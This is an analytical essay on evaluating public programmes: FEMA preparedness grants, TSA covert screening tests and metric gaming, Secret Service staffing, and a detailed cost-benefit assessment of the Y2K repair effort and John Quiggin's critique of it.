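DHS gives states and cities money to prepare for attacks and disasters, mostly through the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA). Congress appropriated about $39 billion for these grants from 2002 to 2012, according to GAO. Auditors could trace the money to radios, training and protective suits, but FEMA could not say how much better prepared the country had become.

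A 2007 law required FEMA to measure the results of its grants. FEMA issued a list of target capabilities that year but made limited progress in measuring them, according to GAO's *Measuring Disaster Preparedness*. Government Technology (2011) reported that GAO and Congress were still worried that nobody could demonstrate what the roughly $34 billion spent by then had bought. At a 2013 U.S. House hearing, a member complained that the measures were still missing after nearly six years, but added that "anecdotally, we know that these grants have made a difference."

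According to GAO, FEMA had each state identify its main threats, decide what it would need to deal with them, and rate its own progress. This helps a state plan, but the ratings are hard to compare between states. Suppose one state aims to shelter 10,000 people and has room for 8,000, while another aims to shelter 2,000 and meets its goal. The first would report 80% and the second 100%, although the first can shelter four times as many people. States also have reason to report progress when they want credit for past grants and to report gaps when they want new grants.

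FEMA then revised the system, and GAO's *National Preparedness* (2018) reported that it was too early to know how the changes would affect grants. GAO's *National Preparedness* (2020) found that the grants had helped build some capabilities but that gaps remained. By then, states understood their own weaknesses fairly well, but FEMA had still not used their information to work out what the whole country needed or what closing the gaps would cost. *GAO Urges DHS to Address Cybersecurity, Disaster Response Recommendations* (Edwards, 2026) reported that disaster response was again among GAO's priority recommendations to DHS in July 2026.

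The missing evidence matters more now because the White House's *Department of Homeland Security*, a chapter of the 2027 budget proposal, calls for cuts to FEMA grants. After more than two decades of spending, neither supporters nor opponents of the cuts have a good estimate of what the country would lose. FEMA could get part of that estimate from unannounced drills. Inspectors could ask a sample of counties to open a shelter or restore radio contact within a fixed time, then compare counties that had received large grants with similar ones that had not.

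### Covert tests

Covert testers try to smuggle weapons and fake bombs past airport screeners to measure how often the screeners detect them. DHS's account of TSA's work in 2025 describes passenger volumes, waiting times and new equipment, but does not include a detection rate.

The public has learned the results of airport screening tests mainly through leaks. In June 2015, ABC News reported that testers from the DHS inspector general's office had gotten past TSA screeners in 67 of 70 attempts. One tester set off an alarm, and the officer who then patted him down missed a fake bomb taped to his back. DHS reassigned TSA's acting head, and TSA retrained its screeners. In 2017, ABC News reported that a new round of tests had a failure rate of about 80%. The inspector general's public summary gave no rate, but it described weaknesses in equipment, procedures and screener performance.

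If the 70 attempts were a fair sample, the true detection rate was probably between 1% and 12%. The sample may not have been fair, because testers who know the equipment can aim for its weak points. An untrained attacker might do worse, so the leaked rate is best read as the detection rate for skilled attackers. The apparent improvement by 2017 is also uncertain, since neither the number of tests nor their difficulty is public.

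Even so, the 70 tests provided far better evidence about screeners than years without a bombing. If checkpoints would have missed 95% of bombers, detection there cannot explain why so few planes were bombed. Bombers must have been rare, been stopped earlier, or stayed away because they thought the screening was better than it was.

A covert test measures the chance of detection given an attempt. To get from there to the number of attacks, an analyst also needs to know how many attempts there are:

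- successful attacks per year = N × (1 − d)

Suppose TSA raises its detection rate from 5% to 20%. The improvement would prevent one additional attack about every seven years if there is one attempt a year, but only about every 67 years if there is one attempt every ten years. Tests of the detection rate would give the same results in both cases, so they can improve a break-even analysis but cannot replace its estimate of the threat.

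The number of attempts, N, may also depend on the detection rate, d, because people who expect to be caught may not try. Tests don't measure how many attackers were deterred, and testers can't easily imitate how real attackers choose where to try. If an airport has nine lanes that detect 90% of bombs and one that detects 10%, testers who pick lanes at random will find an average detection rate of 82%. An attacker who knows about the weak lane can choose it and face only a 10% chance of detection.

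The weak point in airport security may be outside passenger screening. Newhouse (2026), in *Airport workers got security badges before TSA completed background checks, watchdog finds*, reports that auditors found TSA had failed to enforce its screening rules for workers at about 20 airports. Some workers kept active badges for months despite disqualifying security notices. Even a perfect score at the passenger checkpoint would not measure the risk from someone who can walk around it.

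Tests are also useful only if someone fixes the weaknesses they reveal. In 2019, GAO found that since 2015 TSA's covert testers had submitted nine weaknesses to a special process for resolving them. By September 2018, TSA had not formally resolved any of them through that process.

### When a measure becomes a target

Donald Campbell, who had studied the Connecticut speeding crackdown, argued in the 1970s that the more officials rely on a number to make decisions, the more pressure people feel to distort it. The economist Charles Goodhart made a similar point about monetary policy, and the idea is now often called Goodhart's law. Managers choose a measure because it has tended to rise and fall with what they want. Once they reward it, staff look for the easiest way to raise it, which may do nothing for the original goal, so the measure becomes a less reliable sign of progress toward that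 goal.

Covert tests can also be gamed. At San Francisco's airport, where a private company screened passengers under TSA supervision, managers from both organizations followed undercover testers on security cameras in 2003 and 2004 and warned screeners that they were coming. The inspector general, who exposed the practice in 2006, had therefore been measuring how well the airport spotted testers rather than how well it screened passengers. A subtler problem is that screeners who see the same fake bomb in every test can learn to recognize it without getting better at finding real ones. Varying the objects, times and people involved can reduce these problems, as can having an outside body with no stake in the score run some of the tests.

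A target can also draw effort away from work it doesn't cover. After the immigration agency made more than twice as many arrests as its 2025 goal, DHS raised the annual target to 400,000, nearly two and a half times the number it had just made. PBS News' *Trump's mass deportations led to a big drop in fentanyl investigations* (2026) reported that a federal watchdog later found that DHS's focus on mass deportations had sharply reduced investigations of illegal fentanyl. The target may not have caused the drop, since the administration wanted more deportations anyway. But someone who looked only at the arrest measure would have seen a record year and missed the drop in fentanyl investigations.

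The choice of measures will matter even more if private companies take over airport screening. The 2027 budget would begin that shift, and TSA has proposed cutting 8,385 positions in the same year. A government can easily write waiting times and costs into a contract. Unless it also pays for detection and keeps contractors from learning when tests will happen, companies will have much more reason to move the line quickly than to find bombs.

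### Scoring managers when attacks are rare

The usual defense of activity measures is that attacks are too rare to judge managers by, and the arithmetic supports this. Suppose a well-run unit has a 1% chance of a successful attack each year and a badly run one has a 3% chance. Over a three-year term, 97% of the good managers and 91% of the bad ones would finish without a successful attack. With equal numbers of each, about a quarter of the managers blamed for an attack would be good ones. Attacks also depend on the attackers, whom the manager doesn't control.

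For years DHS reported the share of people under Secret Service protection who arrived and departed safely. The figure was routinely 100%, but even a perfect result can reveal little about the agency's performance. In July 2024, a gunman with a clear line of sight from a nearby roof shot Donald Trump. This was the first time since 1981 that anyone had fired at a current or former president, according to NOTUS's *The Secret Service Risked ‘Mission Effectiveness’ with Understaffing, Watchdog Says*.

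This defense justifies leaving attacks out of a manager's score, but not counting passengers or reports instead. Managers control whether staff search properly, whether known faults are fixed and whether posts are filled. In 2023 and 2024, the Secret Service had filled only about 8,000 of its roughly 10,000 authorized positions. Investigators concluded that the shortage had put its protective work at risk. The shortage may not have caused the lapse in 2024, but the vacancies could have been counted before the shooting.

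## The year 2000 repair program and the failures that still occurred

Before the year 2000, computer managers knew to the second when many of their systems might fail, and they could set a clock forward to see what would happen. Security agencies rarely know when an attack will come, and they cannot stage a real one to test their defenses. The evidence about the year 2000 threat is therefore much better than the evidence about terrorism, although people still argue about what the repairs achieved.

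### Minus 50 years old

Many programs stored only the last two digits of a year and assumed that the first two were 19. To find the age of someone born in 1950, such a program subtracted 50 from the current year. This gave the right age in 1999 (99 − 50 = 49) but would give −50 in 2000 (00 − 50 = −50). Some programs would then stop, while others would continue with a wrong result. A program that ignored the minus sign would get the right age for this person, 50, but would get 70 instead of 30 for someone born in 1970. The same fault made a credit card that expired in 2000 appear to have expired in 1900.

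Storing years as two digits was originally a sensible way to save space. In the early 1960s, computer memory cost about $1 per byte, enough for a single character, according to the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem's *Investigating the Impact of the Year 2000 Problem*. A punched card held only 80 characters. Few programmers expected their programs to still be in use in 2000. The Congressional Research Service's *Year 2000 Problem* explains that when memory became cheap, programmers kept using two-digit years out of habit and so that new systems could exchange data with old ones.

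The fault affected business software and *embedded chips*, which are processors built into equipment such as pumps, elevators and medical devices. Business software calculates ages, interest and expiry dates, so wrong years could corrupt its records or stop it from working. Most embedded chips do not use the date. Some measure elapsed time by subtracting one clock reading from another, so a pump controller running at midnight might calculate that time had gone backward. If the pump was off at midnight, it might work normally afterward, because both readings would come from the same century. A controller that did fail might need only a restart.

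### Finding and fixing the dates

Organizations began with an inventory, which was often harder than expected. Martyn Thomas, a software engineer, led the consulting firm Deloitte & Touche's international work on the problem. In *What Really Happened in Y2K?*, Thomas (2017) recalled addressing 60 computing directors from a large British group of companies. None was confident that they could rebuild the group's key systems without introducing errors. Staff had changed programs without recording what they did, and many had since left.

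Programmers could then expand every year to four digits, which was the most reliable repair but meant changing stored data and every connected system. A cheaper method, called windowing, kept two digits and added a rule, such as reading 00 to 19 as 2000 to 2019 and 20 to 99 as 1920 to 1999. This only postponed the problem, and two systems with different rules could interpret the same two-digit year differently. Many organizations replaced old systems instead of repairing them.

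Testing followed the repairs, and some experts thought it took up to half of the total cost. In the Commerce Department study *The Economics of Y2K and the Impact on the United States*, Brown and Campbell (1999) reported that some specialists had found defects in 5% to 10% of software that programmers had already repaired and extensively checked. The study also cited a survey in which about 10% of businesses chose to *fix on failure* for equipment with embedded chips, meaning they would repair it only if it broke.

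Finally, organizations made contingency plans. They arranged to run equipment by hand and kept extra technicians on duty over the New Year. Some set their clocks back. Auckland set the clock on its central traffic-light system to 1970, the NZ Herald reported. Many of the later outages may have been short only because somebody was waiting to fix them.

### What the work cost

The most common estimate of U.S. spending on year 2000 repairs is $100 billion. Brown and Campbell compared several estimates and reached a similar figure, or about $365 per resident. John Koskinen, who led the president's council on the problem, put spending at $100 billion in the United States and $200 billion worldwide, according to Nextgov's *World spent $200 billion on Y2K fixes, U.S. says* (1999). The Senate committee's final report, *Y2K Aftermath* (2000), collected other estimates.

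| Estimate by | United States | World |
|---|---|---|
| Commerce Department | About $100 billion | |
| John Koskinen | $100 billion | $200 billion |
| International Data Corporation, a research firm | $134 billion | $320 billion |
| Gartner, a research firm | $150–225 billion | |
| A Newsweek journalist | | $500 billion |

The federal share is better documented, at about $8.5 billion, although the White House budget office put it at $8.34 billion. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Is Putting Y2K Behind It, Commerce Dept. Says* gave higher figures for 1995 to 2001, with $114 billion for the country and $10 billion for the federal government.

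Nobody added up the actual bills for the year 2000 repairs, and many organizations estimated their costs at a dollar per line of code. In 1996 repairs cost $1 to $2 a line, and people expected the price to rise above $4 by 1998. Better tools cut it to a few cents instead, according to the International Y2K Cooperation Center (2000), which national governments used to coordinate their preparations. Estimates of a dollar a line could therefore be far too high for work done late.

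Replacing systems also makes the cost of the repair program harder to measure. Suppose a company spent $10 million in 1998 on an accounting system that it would otherwise have bought in 2001. The program's cost was only the cost of buying the system three years early, about $1.6 million at 6% interest. Counting the full $10 million would make the program look about six times as expensive as it was.

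### Faults found before 2000

Clock tests were the most direct evidence that the danger was real. In 1997 Chrysler set the clocks at a Michigan assembly plant to December 31, 1999. The security system shut down, and nobody could enter or leave. Thomas reported that when a Swedish nuclear utility tried a similar test in 1998, the reactor's computers failed to recognize the date and shut the reactor down. The utility would have lost electricity and money, but a reactor should also shut down when its computers fail.

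Other tests indicated how common the faults were. Kraft, the food company, checked 832 industrial controllers. About 83 used dates, and roughly three of those (4%) had a problem. That is only 0.4% of all the controllers, but Kraft could not safely ignore them, because a production line has to stop if cooking times can't be tracked. Visa found that 10% of card machines could not handle cards that expired after 1999. In Auckland, tests of 14,000 pieces of hospital equipment found none that threatened patients.

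Thomas also described a fault his consultants had found on BP's oil platforms that would have caused significant disruption. BP told them that this discovery alone justified the whole repair program. Thomas had a professional stake in showing that the work was necessary, and a client's satisfaction is weaker evidence than a published test. But he also said that some suppliers had exaggerated the threat to sell new equipment, and that some had refused to certify devices they knew contained no clock.

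Systems that processed future dates began failing years before 2000. In a group of 128 large American companies, the share that had experienced a date problem rose from 7% in December 1997 to 37% by March 1998. In the last days of 1999, British card machines that checked dates four working days ahead began rejecting valid cards, and retailers claimed they lost $5 million in sales. These failures show that the fault could disrupt businesses, but also that businesses could survive it. The failures were easier to handle because they did not all happen at once.

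In May 1999 Gartner forecast that 25% of Y2K failures would occur before 2000 and only 8% within two weeks of New Year's Day, according to Computerworld's *Y2K failures to increase soon, says Gartner* (1999). If the forecast was right, observers could learn little about most of the failures from a quiet New Year's night.

### Failures after the date change

The Senate committee received reports of hundreds of failures and concluded that none had caused serious disruption. It used sources it considered reliable but could not verify each case or confirm that a date fault had caused it. The reports include a half-hour power cut in Nevada, which could have had an ordinary cause.

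The Pentagon lost its ability to process data from some intelligence satellites for two and a half hours. According to Thomas, its first remedy provided only a little data from five satellites for several days. The failure was potentially very serious because a crisis could have begun while analysts had little data, but neither Thomas nor the committee reported any resulting harm. Thomas attributed the failure to a faulty repair, so it is evidence that the repair program itself created a risk.

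**Medical systems.** The worst known harm occurred in Britain, where nine hospitals used a computer system that combined laboratory results with a woman's age to estimate her chance of having a baby with Down's syndrome. From January 2000 it calculated ages incorrectly. More than 150 women received wrong results, and some who should have been classed as high-risk were told they needed no further tests. A health visitor, a nurse who sees families at home, uncovered the error after noticing an unusual number of affected babies. The committee had published its list in February 2000, too early to include this error. Most of the medical faults on the list were much less serious, such as wrong dates on printouts. Three dialysis machines stopped in Egypt, which could have endangered patients, but staff quickly fixed them.

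Seven American nuclear plants had minor faults in systems unrelated to safety, and British and Spanish plants had trouble with monitoring or other noncritical computers. The most serious nuclear plant failure on the committee's list was a system failure that cut a Ukrainian plant's power generation by 45%. Thomas cited 15 reactor shutdowns in four countries, but that figure came from a news page that had since disappeared. The committee listed no shutdowns, so the figure should not be given much weight.

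Most of the other failures were nuisances, though a few could have endangered people.

| Failure | Consequence |
|---|---|
| Medicare payment system | $50 million in payments arrived a day late |
| Navajo Nation police dispatch | Seven of eight servers failed, and staff worked by hand until January 19 |
| Wind-shear warnings at six US airports | Technicians restored all of them in just over two hours |
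| Heating in South Korean apartments | About 900 families lost heat |
| Delaware slot machines | 800 machines shut down |
| New York video store | A customer received a bill for $91,250 for a rental 100 years overdue |

Hurried replacements also caused damage. An Australian utility could no longer issue accurate bills or collect payments, ran out of money, and needed a rescue by the state government. An evaluation of the repair program should subtract losses like these from the harm the program prevented.

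### From 2–3% to 0.001%

In late 1998 and early 1999, analysts expected 2% to 3% of embedded chips to fail. After analyzing tests from the last quarter of 1999, they expected 0.001%, according to the Senate committee. For a million chips, the expected number of failures fell from between 20,000 and 30,000 to 10.

A revision that large should have changed which chips were worth checking. Suppose inspecting a chip costs $20 and finds every fault. If 2% of chips are faulty, inspection is worthwhile whenever a failure would cost more than $1,000 ($20 ÷ 0.02). If 0.001% are faulty, a failure would have to cost more than $2 million. At the lower rate, a factory should still inspect a chip that could cause an explosion, but not one in an office coffee machine.

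The new rate came too late to save much money. If Americans spent the $29 billion reported for 1999 evenly over the year, they spent only about $7 billion in the last quarter, and much of that went to business software, which the revision did not affect. An earlier random sample would have been more useful. By the rule of three, finding no faults in 3,000 randomly chosen chips would have shown that the failure rate was probably no higher than about 0.1%, far below the forecast. But companies had been reluctant to share test results for fear of lawsuits, and Congress did not limit their liability for honest disclosures until October 1998.

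The two rates may also describe different groups of chips. Tech Monitor reported that, before 2000, Gartner's Andy Kyte put the chance of failure for the simple controllers in products like washing machines at 1 in 100,000, also 0.001%. He predicted that 7% of processors mounted alongside a clock would malfunction temporarily and 2% persistently. He also predicted that at least 35% of large control systems, such as those in factories and telephone networks, would process some data incorrectly.

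If the 0.001% failure rate was an average over all chips, a small group could have had a much higher rate. As many as 1 in 2,000 chips could have had a 2% failure rate without raising the average above 0.001%. The low figure was therefore a good reason to stop checking simple devices, but not to stop testing the control systems of power stations and chemical plants.

The International Y2K Cooperation Center found that when a chip failed in an electricity or telephone network, managers often got incorrect information but the service continued. Someone deciding how much to spend needed to know how many faults would stop a service, and neither the old failure rate nor the new one measured that.

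The Senate committee judged the spending justified because the evidence in 1998 and early 1999 pointed to a severe risk. The committee was partly judging its own work, since it had held 35 hearings to encourage repairs. Its argument is still a fair defense of decisions made then, but it does not justify routine checks of simple chips after the new results were known.

### Why the list of failures is incomplete

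Companies and governments gained nothing by reporting a fault they had already fixed, and they risked embarrassment or lawsuits. Robert Bennett, who chaired the Senate's Y2K committee, said many people abroad had kept quiet out of embarrassment, according to the Deseret News article *Bennett disbands panel on Y2K bug*.

The official figures support this explanation. Thirty-two countries, including Britain, Canada, Germany and Australia, reported no incidents to the International Y2K Cooperation Center, although reliable news services had found many there. In Britain, a registry system had put 1900 on birth certificates, and surveys suggested that about 5% of private firms had computer failures. Surveys are better evidence than voluntary reports because they also reach firms that would not have reported failures on their own.

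The missing reports are unlikely to include a disaster such as a national blackout, which a government could not have hidden. The record is much less reliable for billing errors, brief factory stoppages and faulty medical results, which an organization could fix quietly or fail to notice. The missing reports also complicate comparisons with countries that made few repairs, because an official count of zero could mean either that nothing failed or that nobody reported the failures.

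## Would the year 2000 bug have done serious damage without the repairs?

We can't observe what would have happened on January 1, 2000 without the repairs. The closest comparison is with countries and small firms that had done little to prepare, and most of them also had few problems. The Australian economist John Quiggin, who had expressed doubts in newspaper columns since 1998, thought this showed that the danger had been small. In *The Y2K scare* (2004), he accepted that the repairs had prevented some minor problems, but argued that most of the money was wasted and that the evidence available by early 1999 justified a cheaper policy.

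### Quiggin's case against the spending

Experts had expected some countries to do badly, but Japan, China, Russia, Italy and Eastern Europe all avoided serious breakdowns. The Christian Science Monitor's *A tech-linked world faces 'Y2K'* reported forecasts that half of Japan's companies would suffer a failure in an essential system, compared with 15% in the United States. In September 1999 a Senate panel warned of possible breakdowns in China, Russia and Italy, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Y2K Problems Abroad Could Hurt U.S., Study Finds*. Italy's official Y2K body had first met only that February, and the country repaired only critical systems. According to Quiggin, Eastern Europe almost entirely ignored the problem.

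Small American firms were also poorly prepared. In early 1999, half of small and medium-sized businesses and more than 90% of doctors' offices had not addressed the problem, according to the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem. In an April survey, 28% of small businesses that might be exposed said they planned to do nothing. Few reported failures in January 2000. The president's council on the problem attributed this to companies' reluctance to report faults they had already fixed. Surveys before the date change had found that more than 70% of companies had already had a date failure, but the public had heard about almost none of these failures. Quiggin replied that if the council's explanation was right, most small firms had successfully waited for faults to appear and then fixed them.

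Quiggin also used the failures of 1999 to predict those of 2000. Gartner had estimated that 35% of failures would occur in 1999, and its figures implied about twice as many in 2000. Many organizations began their 2000 financial year during 1999, but Quiggin knew of no reports that a critical system had failed. He therefore applied Gartner's ratio to zero critical failures, so his best estimate for 2000 was also zero, even without further repairs.

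This was a sensible use of early data, but it doesn't rule out some critical failures. By the rule of three, a year with no critical failures is consistent with an expected number as high as three, and Gartner's proportions would then imply five or six in 2000. The failures of 1999 were also an unrepresentative sample, because they excluded equipment that reads only the current date and so wouldn't fail until the date changed. Gartner's timeline showed a separate spike for embedded systems around New Year.

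Quiggin replied that changing the battery in an embedded system resets its clock, so a device that could not work with a wrong date would already have failed. This is persuasive for simple devices but less so for computers that run a factory on a schedule. Quiggin also argued that earlier leap years would have attracted publicity if date errors were dangerous. But Thomas describes an aluminum plant whose control software could not handle the 366th day of 1996. The plant shut down, which damaged equipment and delayed production for a long time. A sister plant in Tasmania ran the same software, but its staff heard about the failure in time to override it by hand, which saved millions of dollars.

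Quiggin's complaint that nobody evaluated the program properly is harder to answer. Australia had spent an estimated 12 billion Australian dollars, but its 17-page official report did not try to compare costs and benefits. In the United States, Stephen Horn, the chairman of a House subcommittee, said, "Was the money well spent? Of course it was." Computerworld reported that the panel cited corporate spending as evidence, reasoning that boards of directors would not have allowed waste. But the boards had the same poor information as everyone else, and many feared lawsuits, so their spending shows only that they thought the repairs were prudent.

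### Was Italy really unprepared?

Italy is useful as a comparison only if it shows what happens without repairs. The Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem was surprised by how little went wrong abroad, and offered four explanations:

- Outsiders knew little about how automated other countries' power and telephone networks were, or how well prepared they were.
- Many countries made more repairs in the last two months of 1999 than outsiders realized.
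- Multinational companies did a great deal to prepare the countries where they operated.
- Countries that started too late for repairs relied on contingency plans, such as running equipment by hand, and these worked better than expected.

The committee offered these explanations only after its own warnings had proved wrong, which is a reason for caution, but some of them have independent support. Before the date change, the International Y2K Cooperation Center predicted that the effects would be moderate, partly because most infrastructure made limited use of digital controls, as the E-Commerce Times reported.

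The best evidence about the multinationals comes from a conference of year 2000 managers in January 2000. *Why the Century Date Change Occurred So Smoothly* (Umpleby, 2017) describes how Italy's national coordinator spent several months without an office, staff or budget. When the coordinator contacted important utilities, they answered, "It's been fixed." Multinationals had apparently been working with them, and nobody had told the government. Shell, for example, ran technical training and shared information about vulnerable systems. Italian banks were also rewriting software for the euro, so they may have fixed some dates without recording the work as year 2000 spending.

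American embassies had heard similar news from multinationals by November 1999, so the US government decided not to evacuate its citizens or store large amounts of emergency supplies abroad. Quiggin noticed that Western governments had quietly dropped evacuation plans, and inferred that they no longer believed in the threat. Umpleby's account suggests instead that they had learned about the repairs. But that account relies mostly on what managers recalled, and nobody counted how many Italian systems had been repaired.

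Russia and Ukraine also took precautions. Some of their coal, oil and gas power plants had faulty automatic controls, so staff ran the plants by hand, and American and European organizations helped local engineers repair essential equipment. The holiday helped by reducing demand. Umpleby mentions one report that electricity use had fallen to a third of its normal level. Some power equipment failed, but customers didn't notice because other plants had plenty of spare capacity.

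### Fewer computers, later repairs and borrowed fixes

Defenders of the spending also argued that poorer countries had fewer computers to fix. *Were the Y2K Preparations in Vain?*, an article from early 2000, cited Paraguay, where people ran the water and electricity systems largely by hand. Quiggin accepted this argument for very poor countries but called it absurd for Italy, where computers were everywhere. Countries that relied on older computers should, if anything, have had more trouble, because old programs were the most likely to have the fault. That is a good objection, but it would be better to compare how many old programs ran something important, which nobody measured.

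The International Y2K Cooperation Center compared spending in 50 countries, adjusted for the number of automated systems in each. Its index ranged from $318 in Sweden to $2 in Bulgaria. Because of the adjustment, differences in the number of computers cannot explain much of this gap. But countries that started later also paid less for the same work. If the price of repairing a line of code fell from $1.50 in 1996 to 3 cents, and Sweden paid the higher price and Bulgaria the lower, the 159-fold difference in spending would reflect a roughly threefold difference in work. The effect of price was probably smaller than this, since Sweden did not do all its work at 1996 prices. Even so, Bulgaria's low spending does not show that it made almost no repairs.

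Late starters could also reuse what others had learned. *Reflection on Y2K* (Young, 2000) used surveys of people who had worked on the problem and found that even companies that started late usually met the deadline. The Conversation argued that software updates released worldwide had protected people who did not prepare. This is plausible for standard products, but an update only protects a computer if somebody installs it, and it does nothing for programs a company wrote for itself.

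The cheapest repair was to set the clock back. Dates fell on the same days of the week in 1972 as in 2000, so a heating controller set to 1972 would still turn off at weekends. A bank could not do this for its accounts, because it has to put the right date on its payments. According to the Senate committee, most fixes outside the United States were temporary clock changes of this kind. These changes weaken Quiggin's comparison, because they show that these countries had treated many of their systems. They also strengthen the case against the spending, because if an almost free repair was good enough for so much equipment, other countries had probably spent too much on theirs.

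Comparing countries therefore mostly means comparing early, expensive repairs with late, cheap ones. The comparison is good evidence that some countries overpaid, but poor evidence about what would have happened without any repairs.

### Could everyone have waited?

Quiggin argued that if Italy could rely on other countries' work, Australia should have considered doing the same to save much of its A$12 billion. Quiggin also saw a contradiction in the official account, which said that late starters had managed with borrowed information even though experts had insisted that organizations must check vast numbers of individual devices.

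There is no contradiction if somebody had to check each type of device once. In the Office of International Information Programs' *What Happened to Y2K?* (2000), John Koskinen of the president's council gave the example of elevators, which people had thought were at risk until about a year of testing showed they were not. After that, nobody else needed to worry about them. By mid-1999, the American chemical industry and the Environmental Protection Agency had published a list of the chemical plant systems at risk. Checking every device in a plant made sense in 1997 but was much harder to justify by 1999.

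If every country had waited for another to test the elevators, there would have been no test results to use. Large organizations could not have waited anyway, because their repairs took years. US government agencies began coordinated work in 1995 and were still repairing systems in mid-1999, and the biggest banks also needed several years. Much of their software was their own, so no other country could fix it for them. Quiggin's reply is therefore right about elevators, office equipment and most small firms, but much weaker for an Australian bank or benefits agency.

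### When to fix on failure

Quiggin's alternative was to repair critical systems in advance and to fix everything else on failure. Suppose a system has a probability *q* of failing, and a failure would cost *F* to repair and do *D* of damage in the meantime. Checking and repairing the system in advance costs *c*. If advance repairs always work, they are worthwhile when

- c < q × (F + D).

Suppose a shop would have to pay $2,000 to have its stock system checked. If the system has a 10% chance of failing, and a failure would cost $1,000 to repair and $3,000 in lost sales, the expected cost of waiting is only $400, so the shop should wait. Now suppose a benefits agency would have to pay $5 million to check a payment system with a 50% chance of failing. If a failure would cost $2 million to repair and do $30 million of harm to people who are not paid, the expected cost of waiting is $16 million,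 so the agency should repair the system in advance.

The formula treats each system separately, but *F* and *D* both rise when many systems fail at once, because programmers become scarce and every repair takes longer. Quiggin's 2024 blog post *Y2K* restated the argument, and an engineer who had worked on laboratory software replied in the comments. The engineer wrote that medical laboratories handle large numbers of samples that spoil quickly, so a failure would have created a backlog as well as delaying urgent tests. This is one anonymous recollection, but it describes a real weakness in waiting for systems to fail before repairing them.

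At the January conference, managers reported that 80% of failures had been insignificant, 16% had caused brief interruptions and 4% significant ones. These figures may understate the risk of waiting, because organizations had repaired their most important systems first, so the remaining failures were probably milder than those the repairs had prevented.

Quiggin's position in 2024 was close to that of the programmers who objected to it. Quiggin agreed that the repairs had been necessary and successful in large organizations whose essential systems needed correct dates. But Quiggin had served on the board of a government organization that mainly published reports and had no such systems, and the official advice there included checking the microwave ovens. The remaining disagreement is mostly about how many systems were critical.

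### What share prices reveal

From late 1998, American companies had to tell investors how much they were spending on the problem, which allowed researchers to compare this spending with the companies' value on the stock market. Anderson, Banker and Ravindran (2006), in *Value Implications of Investments in Information Technology*, found that among the 1,000 largest companies, those that spent more tended to be worth more. The same researchers estimated the size of the effect for 476 of these companies with the model

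- market value = a + b × book value + c × earnings + d × year 2000 spending + error,

where book value is roughly what a company owns minus what it owes. In March 1999 *d* was about 62, which means that each extra dollar of spending went with about $62 of extra market value. The researchers used a version of the model that allowed for the possibility that valuable companies simply spent more. The figure fell to about 45 when they also accounted for spending on research and development. In March 2000 it was about 27 without that adjustment, and it stayed at least that high through 2002, after technology shares had crashed, so the stock market bubble cannot fully explain it.

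Prevented failures cannot plausibly explain it either, because a company that spent $10 million would have had to avoid $620 million in losses. Anderson and colleagues thought the gains came mainly from new technology. Many companies used the deadline to replace old programs with a single system that linked their departments. The researchers found the gains in value and later earnings particularly in industries that information technology was transforming. Their result therefore suggests that some of the spending was a good investment, whether or not the bug was dangerous. Well-managed companies may also have spent more, in ways the model could not capture.

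An *event study* compares the change in a company's share price on the day of an announcement with the change that the wider market would predict. One such study found no average effect across all year 2000 announcements. Shares in companies that said they were ready fell by 0.36%, while shares in companies that won repair contracts rose by 0.76%. *Y2K* (King and Winters, 2008) found that bank shares gained nothing when banks announced that they had solved the problem. It also found signs that investors worried about banks that were struggling with it, but the sample was small.

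These results don't show that the repairs were useless, because share prices respond only to news. Suppose investors were already 98% sure a bank would be ready, and thought a failure would cost it 10% of its value. An announcement that removed all doubt would raise the share price by only 0.2%, which is easy to miss among ordinary daily movements. Harm to a bank's customers would also barely affect its share price unless they sued or left.

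Neither kind of study compared repaired systems with similar unrepaired ones. The first kind cannot separate the value of repairs from the value of new systems, and the second kind measures only what investors learned on a particular day.

### A real fault, a large bill and the last dollar

People on both sides often conflate three questions: whether the fault was real, whether the spending as a whole was worth it, and whether the last dollar spent was worth it.

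Clock tests and early failures had shown before 2000 that the fault was real. Koskinen said that Los Angeles County had checked thousands of systems and estimated that about 60% would have stopped. *Were the Y2K Preparations in Vain?* reported that one state had left three computers unrepaired, and all three shut down at the date change. If the state had picked them at random, this would suggest that at least 37% of its computers would have failed without repairs (0.37³ ≈ 0.05), but it may have picked old machines that it expected to fail. The rate was clearly much lower for some equipment, such as the factory controllers at Kraft. There is strong evidence that payroll, benefits and banking systems would have failed without repairs, but much weaker evidence that the power grid would have collapsed.

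Whether the total was worth spending depends on the alternative. Koskinen argued that the New York Stock Exchange could not have opened on January 3 if all work had stopped two years earlier. That may be true, but it is not an objection to Quiggin's policy, which would have included repairing the exchange's critical systems.

The $100 billion spent on repairs in the United States was probably worth it if the alternative was no repairs at all. That sum was about 1% of a year's national output, or roughly four days' worth, and Umpleby reports that repairs usually cost an organization less than 1% of its operating revenue. Widespread failures in payroll and banking could well have done that much damage, although some of the lost business would only have been delayed. Nobody has good evidence that the spending was better than repairing only the critical systems.

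Quiggin's case is strongest for the last dollars spent. Suppose a company spends $3 million looking for faults that would each cost it $200,000. It finds 90 faults with the first million, nine with the second and one with the third. The whole project prevents $20 million in losses, but the last million prevents only $200,000. Brown and Campbell warned before the date change that government agencies and firms in regulated markets had a strong incentive to find and fix every problem, partly because they could pass the cost on to others.

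The research firm IDC interviewed 10,000 companies in 17 countries and concluded that the world had overspent by $66 billion to $76 billion, including up to $41 billion in the United States, according to Accountancy Age's *World has massively overspent on millennium bug ‘hype tax’, claim researchers*. That is less than a quarter of the $320 billion IDC estimated was spent in total. But IDC judged what would have happened with less preparation by looking at countries such as Russia, Bulgaria and Vietnam, so its estimate of overspending has the same weakness as Quiggin's comparison.

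### Data that could have settled the dispute

In 1999 the government could have tested a random sample of unrepaired systems of each type, such as payroll programs, hospital equipment and factory controllers. Engineers could have set the clock forward on isolated copies and recorded whether each system stopped, how long it took to fix and what the failure would have cost. Testing 400 systems of one type would have let them estimate its failure rate to within about five percentage points. Large organizations could also have left a random half of their noncritical systems unrepaired and compared the cost of failures with the cost of repairs.

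In a follow-up survey, researchers could have compared the small firms that planned to do nothing with similar firms that prepared. They would have needed to ask about the age of each firm's software and any last-minute repairs, and to promise confidentiality so that firms would admit to failures.

An evaluator also needed to know how often systems normally fail, because some fail every January. Computerworld's *Y2K* reported an average of 41 large telephone failures from January to March in the previous two years, and reported that connections to 911 emergency centers failed somewhere in the country nearly every week. If telephone failures occur independently, the three-month count could easily range from 28 to 54 by chance alone. A few dozen failures in early 2000 would therefore not have been evidence of date faults.

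Judging whether the last dollar was worth spending required the simplest data. Companies already had to report their costs to investors. If they had also separated the cost of repairs from the cost of new equipment and recorded how many serious faults they found each month, an evaluator could have seen when further checking stopped being worth the money.

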